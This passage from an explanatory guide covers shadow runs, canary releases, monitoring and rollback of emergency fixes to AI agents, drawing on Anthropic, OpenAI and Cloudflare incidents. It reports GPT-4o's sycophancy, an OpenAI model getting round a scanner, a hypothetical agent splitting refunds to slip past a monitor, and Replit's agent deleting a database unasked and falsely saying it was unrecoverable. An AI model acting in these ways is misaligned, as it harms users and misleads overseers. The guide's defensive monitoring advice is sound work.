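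Reversing a software change doesn't reverse its effects, and somebody has to notice the problem first, which weakens the argument that software is easy to put back. Cloudflare's staff knew within three minutes that something was badly wrong, but their customers still lost 25 minutes of service. An AI support agent that politely refused valid refunds would not set off any alarm.

A better objection to testing is that simulators are unreliable and live use gives truer results. This is correct for subtle side effects, which an hour of testing would probably miss anyway. It is much less persuasive for gross failures, such as a prompt line that the agent ignores or one that makes it refuse everybody. A few minutes of simulation can catch these failures, so customers should not have to discover them.

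The opposite position is that every fix, however urgent, must pass some minimum check. The first few minutes of testing do little harm compared with what they can prevent. In the model with no holding measure, the first ten minutes add less than 2 units of harm from waiting and reduce the expected harm of a bad fix by about 8. The real reduction is probably larger, because the first tests catch the most obvious faults. A fixed rule also protects against wishful thinking, since the person who estimates the risk on the day often wrote the fix and wants to finish work.

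Ten minutes can be too long to wait when people are in danger. A robotaxi operator whose cars are driving towards roadworkers should stop them immediately, using a command it can test long before it needs it. The minimum check would then apply only to the new driving software, while the cars are off the road.

The check itself can also break. Cloudflare's testing tool could not handle a change its engineers needed to make, and a rule that every change must pass the tool would have left customers exposed to attack. The rule should therefore require a certain kind of evidence rather than a particular program. If the usual simulator is down, two people can test the fix by playing customers for ten minutes.

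At a minimum, the shop might replay a dozen of Saturday's conversations, try a few late claims for faulty goods and a few messages unrelated to refunds, and confirm that the old prompt can be restored. If the cases are saved in advance, this takes about as long as finding the manager and getting her approval. There is little reason to skip such a short check, and it would have caught the refusal of the broken kettle.

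### Legal deadlines

An operator may also have a deadline set by law, but the main ones concern telling the authorities about a problem. None says how many hours an operator must test an emergency fix. The shop's refund agent would not fall under any of these three:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety rules, 49 CFR Part 573 | Vehicle manufacturers, to NHTSA | Five working days after determining that a safety defect exists |
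| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Generally 15 days after learning of a serious incident; ten days for a death; two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

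The five-day vehicle deadline applies to reporting a defect, not to releasing the fix. A manufacturer can supply missing details later, and Waymo reported its flooding defect while it was still developing the final remedy.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents. If a developer commits in its framework to running certain tests before a changed model goes back into use, skipping them in an emergency could break the law.

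Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 will have little practical effect on these systems until then. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's rules on testing include a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, and a large enough emergency fix could count as a substantial modification.

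Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. An emergency fix that overwrites the faulty version could break this rule, so the operator should first save a complete copy of the old system, which the engineer needs for the incident replay anyway.

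## Releasing the fix in stages, monitoring it and rolling it back

Some faults in the shop's new refund line will appear only when real customers use it. The engineer can limit the harm by releasing the fix in stages: a shadow run, a canary release, wider shares of customers, and finally everyone. Nearly all the published experience with these stages comes from ordinary releases, where people waiting for the new version have an old one that works. In an emergency, they have either the faulty version or a holding measure, so a slow release also does some harm.

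### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the candidate system receives the same live inputs as the system that serves customers, and the operator records its answers without using them. While the shop's refund tool is off, staff decide each refund by hand, and the engineer can also send every request to the repaired agent and compare its decisions with theirs. If the agent would have refused a refund that a colleague gave for a broken kettle, the engineer learns of the mistake without any customer losing money.

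This resembles a traffic replay, but it uses current customers, current order records and the live servers. Using the live servers avoids the kind of software mismatch that probably made OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking inaccurate, and shows whether the candidate answers quickly enough.

Customers in a shadow run are replying to the staff, so the run can't show how they would react to the candidate. The engineer can't give the candidate a working refund tool, or the shop will pay people twice. A tool simulator has to answer any call that would change something. Calls that only read data can go to the real order system, if it can handle the extra load.

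Before moving on, she should read every case where the candidate and the staff disagreed, and check the log for actions the agent should not have attempted. If the candidate makes no wrong decisions in 200 requests, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 1.5 per cent.

There is some experimental evidence for a shadow stage, but only from simulated robots. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put updates to a robot arm's skills through a series of checks. Each run included 18 good updates and 24 deliberately faulty ones. A first screening rejected 18 of the faulty updates and none of the good ones. In a separate experiment, they tested updates in isolation and then in a shadow stage, where each update received the same inputs as the active version but did not control the arm. The shadow stage accounted for 40 per cent of the problems found, including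 every case in which the new skill kept retrying a failed action.

The 40 per cent is a poor guide to what a shadow run would find in real use, because the "live" inputs in that experiment came from a physics simulator and the researchers chose the faults. The experiment does support the more modest claim that a second test under different conditions can find faults that the first one missed.

### The canary release

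A canary release is the first stage in which customers see the candidate's answers and the candidate can harm them. Customers can now argue with a refusal or give up, and the agent and staff can interfere with each other when handling the same refund.

The shop should start the release only if it can withdraw the agent within minutes and has someone watching it, and it needs to label every conversation with the version that handled it. The engineer should assign whole customers to the candidate, not single messages. Otherwise, one person might get a refusal from the agent and a refund from the staff in the same conversation. Assigning by message would also expose more people. At a 1 per cent share, a customer who sends 20 messages would have an 18 per cent chance of reaching the candidate at least once.

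Releasing the fix on small orders first limits the losses, but the shop learns little about how the fix handles orders for washing machines. At some point the release has to include a random sample of all the shop's customers.

The size of the share determines how soon a rare fault appears. Suppose a large service handles a million requests an hour and gives the candidate 1 per cent of them, or 10,000. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in the first hour is

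1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

At a 5 per cent share, the exponent rises to 50,000 and the chance of at least one failure rises to about 99.3 per cent. But a single failure might not attract attention, so the table's last column assumes that people need to see ten before they recognise a pattern. Williams and colleagues made the same assumption when they planned their search for new kinds of misbehaviour.

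| Share of traffic | Requests an hour | Average failures an hour | Chance of at least one in an hour | Time for a 95% chance of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 16 hours |
| 5% | 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 3 hours |
| 25% | 250,000 | 25 | Almost 100% | 38 minutes |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 9 minutes |

These times also hold only if a monitor flags every failure immediately. If it checks only one request in ten, they become ten times as long.

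Stages need to be longer when the operator depends on complaints to find faults. Suppose it takes three days for anyone to connect the complaints with the new version. An operator who spends one hour each at 1, 5 and 25 per cent, and then releases to everyone, will have caused about 6,900 failures by the end of the three days. An operator who stays at 1 per cent throughout will have caused about 72. The length of a stage should therefore depend mainly on how long people take to recognise a fault, which is often much longer than the fault takes to occur. paddo makes the same point about prompt changes, arguing that six hours at 5 per cent is useless if complaints reveal the problem only three weeks later.

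Seeing a failure also doesn't prove that the candidate is worse than the version it replaces, which may fail in the same way just as often. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one to two failures in 10,000, the large service would need to send 1 per cent of its traffic to the candidate for about 16 hours and compare the results with those from the rest. If it checks the comparison repeatedly, it needs a sequential test, as in simulation.

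A small shop can't detect such rare faults. If it receives 500 refund requests a day and gives the agent one in ten, the agent handles 50. A fault that affects 2 per cent of requests has about a 64 per cent chance of appearing on the first day, but one that affects one in 10,000 would take 200 days on average to appear. But with so few conversations, two people can read all 50 each day.

### Widening the share

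Published schedules for wider release come from conventional software and vary widely. According to paddo's summary, the web hosting company Vercel releases a change to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 per cent of users, with six hours at each stage, so it reaches everyone after a day. Amazon starts with one machine, then moves to a small region, and takes most of a week. That is slow for an emergency fix, but the shop could accept it if its staff can keep paying refunds by hand.

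Giving the fixed agent a larger share of refunds exposes it to more unusual customers and increases the load. When it handles only one refund in ten, it may never send the payment service two requests at once. A small canary release therefore doesn't test how the payment service performs under the whole backlog, so the conventional load tests should come first.

Before each increase, the engineer should confirm that enough time has passed for complaints about the previous stage to arrive, and that someone has explained every flagged case. She should also check that the staff could still take the work back from the agent. If half of them have gone home because the agent is doing well, the team can no longer use that holding measure.

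Full release removes the comparison group. The shop could keep a small one for another week by leaving one refund in 20 with the staff. If complaints then rise in both groups, late deliveries are a more likely cause than the new line.

### What to monitor

The engineer should choose the signals before the canary starts, along with the results that would make the shop withdraw the agent. These invented limits suit a canary of 50 refund requests a day:

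| Signal | How the shop measures it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The original fault | A program compares each payment with the delivery date and any fault report | One wrong payment |
| Wrongful refusals | Staff read every refusal on the same day | Two valid claims refused for the same reason |
| Complaints | Staff record which version handled the conversation | Three about the same behaviour |
| Whole sequences of actions | A grader reads the messages and tool calls together | Any attempt to get round a limit |

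A large service would set most of its limits as rates rather than counts, because at a million requests an hour it is certain to get a few complaints about anything.

The wrongful refusals need a separate check because customers who accept them don't complain. The shop can also compare how often the agent and the staff refuse similar requests. If the agent refuses 30 per cent and the staff refuse 15 per cent, something is probably wrong.

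The last row matters because an agent's steps can each look harmless but together lead to a harmful result. Suppose the monitor pauses any session with a refund above £100. An agent trying to finish the task might pay £300 as six refunds of £50, and a monitor that examines one call at a time would allow all six. OpenAI built its whole-session monitor partly because of a similar case in which its long-running internal model took a series of steps to get round a scanner and openly described what it was doing.

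By August 2026, OpenAI had extended this approach. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the full sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models.

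These figures mostly describe internal training and testing, not a service with ordinary customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. The 30 minutes is also a target, and it is counted only from when the system detects something. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent that calls a tool every ten seconds could make 360 calls before anyone paused it. For actions such as payments, the shop therefore also needs a check that runs before each one and can block it.

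### How worse answers escaped Anthropic's checks

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. The company already used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small canary groups. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains in unusual detail why these were not enough.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A fault can therefore reach many more people without anyone widening the release, so an operator has to keep monitoring even after a canary release shows no problems.

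About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. An average over all requests would have understated the problem for the people who got those bad answers.

The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A simple program can detect this, and Anthropic has since added a test for it to its release process.

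The third fault appeared when engineers replaced a workaround with a fix. They had added the workaround in December 2024 because the software sometimes discarded the most likely next token. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, but it had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect answers. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Replacing a temporary restriction with a proper fix carries the same risk, so engineers should test the fix with the restriction removed and keep the restriction ready to restore.

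Anthropic's tests missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so scores on benchmarks that grade the final answer may not change. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not sent them in as feedback. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late that month, and it had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes.

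Its remedies included making tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the live system. The shop could do the same by sending a few dozen invented refund requests through the live agent every hour, with payments blocked, and comparing its decisions with known answers.

It can be hard to tell when an incident has ended. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), by 12 September the company had deployed measures against each cause and saw no ongoing problems. The postmortem gives 16 September as the date by which the routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform. An operator needs to record which version answers each request, because "deployed" may mean only that the rollout has begun.

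Seven months later, Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code. Two of the three faulty changes were the bug that erased the model's reasoning and the line that limited its messages. The third came on 4 March 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long delays, after its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much faster answers. Users disagreed about whether this was worth it, and the company restored the higher setting on 7 April, 34 days later.

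The three changes reached different groups at different times, so together they again looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic believes that one of the changes, the reasoning bug, also caused separate complaints about customers using up their allowances too quickly, because the system had to process the same text again. Monitoring how much computing each session used might have revealed the bug before anyone could measure the loss of quality.

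Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Complaints are noisy evidence, but in both years they appeared before the company's tests identified the faults. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for changes that might make Claude less capable. A soak period keeps a change in limited use for a fixed time before wider release, which allows time for complaints that are slow to arrive.

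### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, or excessively flattering, shows that a canary release can miss a fault. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model would validate people's doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

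A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even 0.1 per cent of them would have been half a million. The problem was that the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured sycophancy because people often give flattery a thumbs-up. OpenAI had just added the same kind of ratings to the model's training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

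The shop could make the same mistake with a customer satisfaction score, because Saturday's faulty agent would get excellent ratings from people whose late refunds it had paid.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the company was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

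OpenAI took about a day to extend the update from its first users to everyone, and two more days to recognise the problem. If it had held the update at a small share of users until Sunday, far fewer people would have used it, though OpenAI would also have had fewer complaints to learn from. The quick prompt change was a sensible emergency fix because it reduced the harm while the slower rollback went ahead. Neither post describes how OpenAI tested the prompt change.

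OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model early and give feedback. These changes are reasonable, but they make releases depend more on judgement, and experts will sometimes raise false alarms. In an emergency, a short delay to investigate a warning is usually acceptable if a good holding measure is in place.

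### Preparing to roll back

Before the canary starts, the shop needs to decide who can roll back the fix. The person on duty should be able to do it without asking the manager, and the engineer who wrote the fix should not be able to veto the rollback. Chapman explains the danger with the aviation term "plan continuation bias". A crew with this bias continues a landing in worsening weather because each new warning seems too small to justify turning away. He reports that NASA researchers found this pattern in nearly half of the crew-error accidents they studied.

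Setting limits in advance makes it harder for an engineer watching a canary to explain away wrongful refusals, for example by blaming the first on an odd customer and the second on a typing error. When Chapman runs an incident, he expects anyone who wants to keep working on a fix to persuade him first. He asks how sure they are of the diagnosis, how long the work will realistically take and what happens if it fails.

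A program can also trigger the rollback. paddo reports that the payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year, and that its system automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases for failing their checks. Nobody outside Stripe knows how many of these reversals were false alarms. False alarms matter more for an emergency fix because each one prolongs the original problem or the holding measure.

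The shop then has to restore everything the fix changed. Suppose that, to match her new line, the engineer had also edited the returns policy the agent looks up. If she restores the old prompt but leaves the edited policy in place, the agent may keep refusing broken kettles. The simplest protection is to save the model, prompt, tools, settings and documents as one numbered release and restore them together.

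A prompt and a model from different releases may not work well together. OpenAI wrote its Sunday prompt for the new GPT-4o, then replaced the model it ran on. Anthropic's prompt line about shorter messages was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it also applied to two older models and made their coding worse. The company has since told its developers to limit such changes to the model they were written for.

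Stored data can cause similar trouble. If the repaired agent marks some orders "awaiting inspection", an old agent that doesn't recognise the label might treat those orders as new requests and pay them. paddo recommends adding new data fields before removing old ones and keeping both for a while, so that either version can run.

A rehearsal can reveal these problems before an emergency. The engineer would switch the agent back, time the process, and check what happens to conversations that are already open. Cloudflare's killswitch had worked before, but it had never been used on the type of rule that failed. In the robot simulations, Qin and colleagues disturbed newly activated skills with problems such as noisy sensors and slow motors. Rolling back restored a safe, working state in 79.6 per cent of attempts.

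The researchers also calculated that the success rate would fall to 58.3 per cent if the system activated updates without first checking that it could still recover from a failure. They derived this figure from existing records, not a new experiment. Both numbers apply to one simulated robot arm and can't be used to estimate a chatbot's failure rate. The check is still a good idea for any system, so before the canary, the engineer should confirm that the old version can run with whatever the new one leaves behind.

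Switching everyone back at once is sometimes risky. The servers may have room for only a little traffic on the old version, or a customer may be halfway through a refund that the old agent can't continue. Chapman also gives the example of a release that has changed a database's structure. In these cases, the operator can restrict the harmful action immediately and roll back the rest of the release in stages. The shop would withdraw the refund tool, let staff finish the open cases, and return the other conversations to the old agent a tenth at a time.

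### What a rollback cannot undo

Rolling back an emergency fix brings back the fault that prompted it. If the shop restores Saturday's agent with its refund tool, the wrong refunds will start again, so it has to restore the holding measure too or go back to a version from before the fault. An older version may also have problems. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, so the previous model probably had it too. After the rollback, the company still planned to change its training methods and system prompts to reduce sycophancy.

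A rollback also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Deletions are sometimes the easiest actions to undo, provided that someone has kept a copy of the data. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database without permission in July 2025. The data could be restored from saved checkpoints, although the agent had wrongly told the customer that this was impossible. An operator should therefore check the backup system to find out what can be recovered, rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

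Some companies sell tools that take regular snapshots of files and databases so that customers can reverse an agent's changes. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which makes one of these tools, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are much harder to undo. The shop can't use a snapshot to reverse a wrong refund, so it would have to ask the customer to return the money.

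The best protection is to delay such actions. If the shop holds each refund for four hours and someone notices a fault within three, it can cancel every wrong payment. Most customers would probably accept the slightly longer wait, since refunds normally take days. The delay also gives the program that checks payments time to run. For critical changes, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using ordinary scripts that follow known steps and save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps needed to restore it.

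Messages are harder to undo because people act on them. A customer who has read that her refund is on its way may already have bought another kettle. If the agent promised the refund by mistake, a second message can correct the error but can't undo her purchase, and the manager may decide to honour the promise. The shop should write these corrections, and the code for any reverse payments, before releasing the fix.

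The shop may also overlook wrongful refusals, because no payment was made. It labelled each conversation with the version that handled it, so staff can list everyone the candidate version refused, review their claims and write to those who should have been paid.
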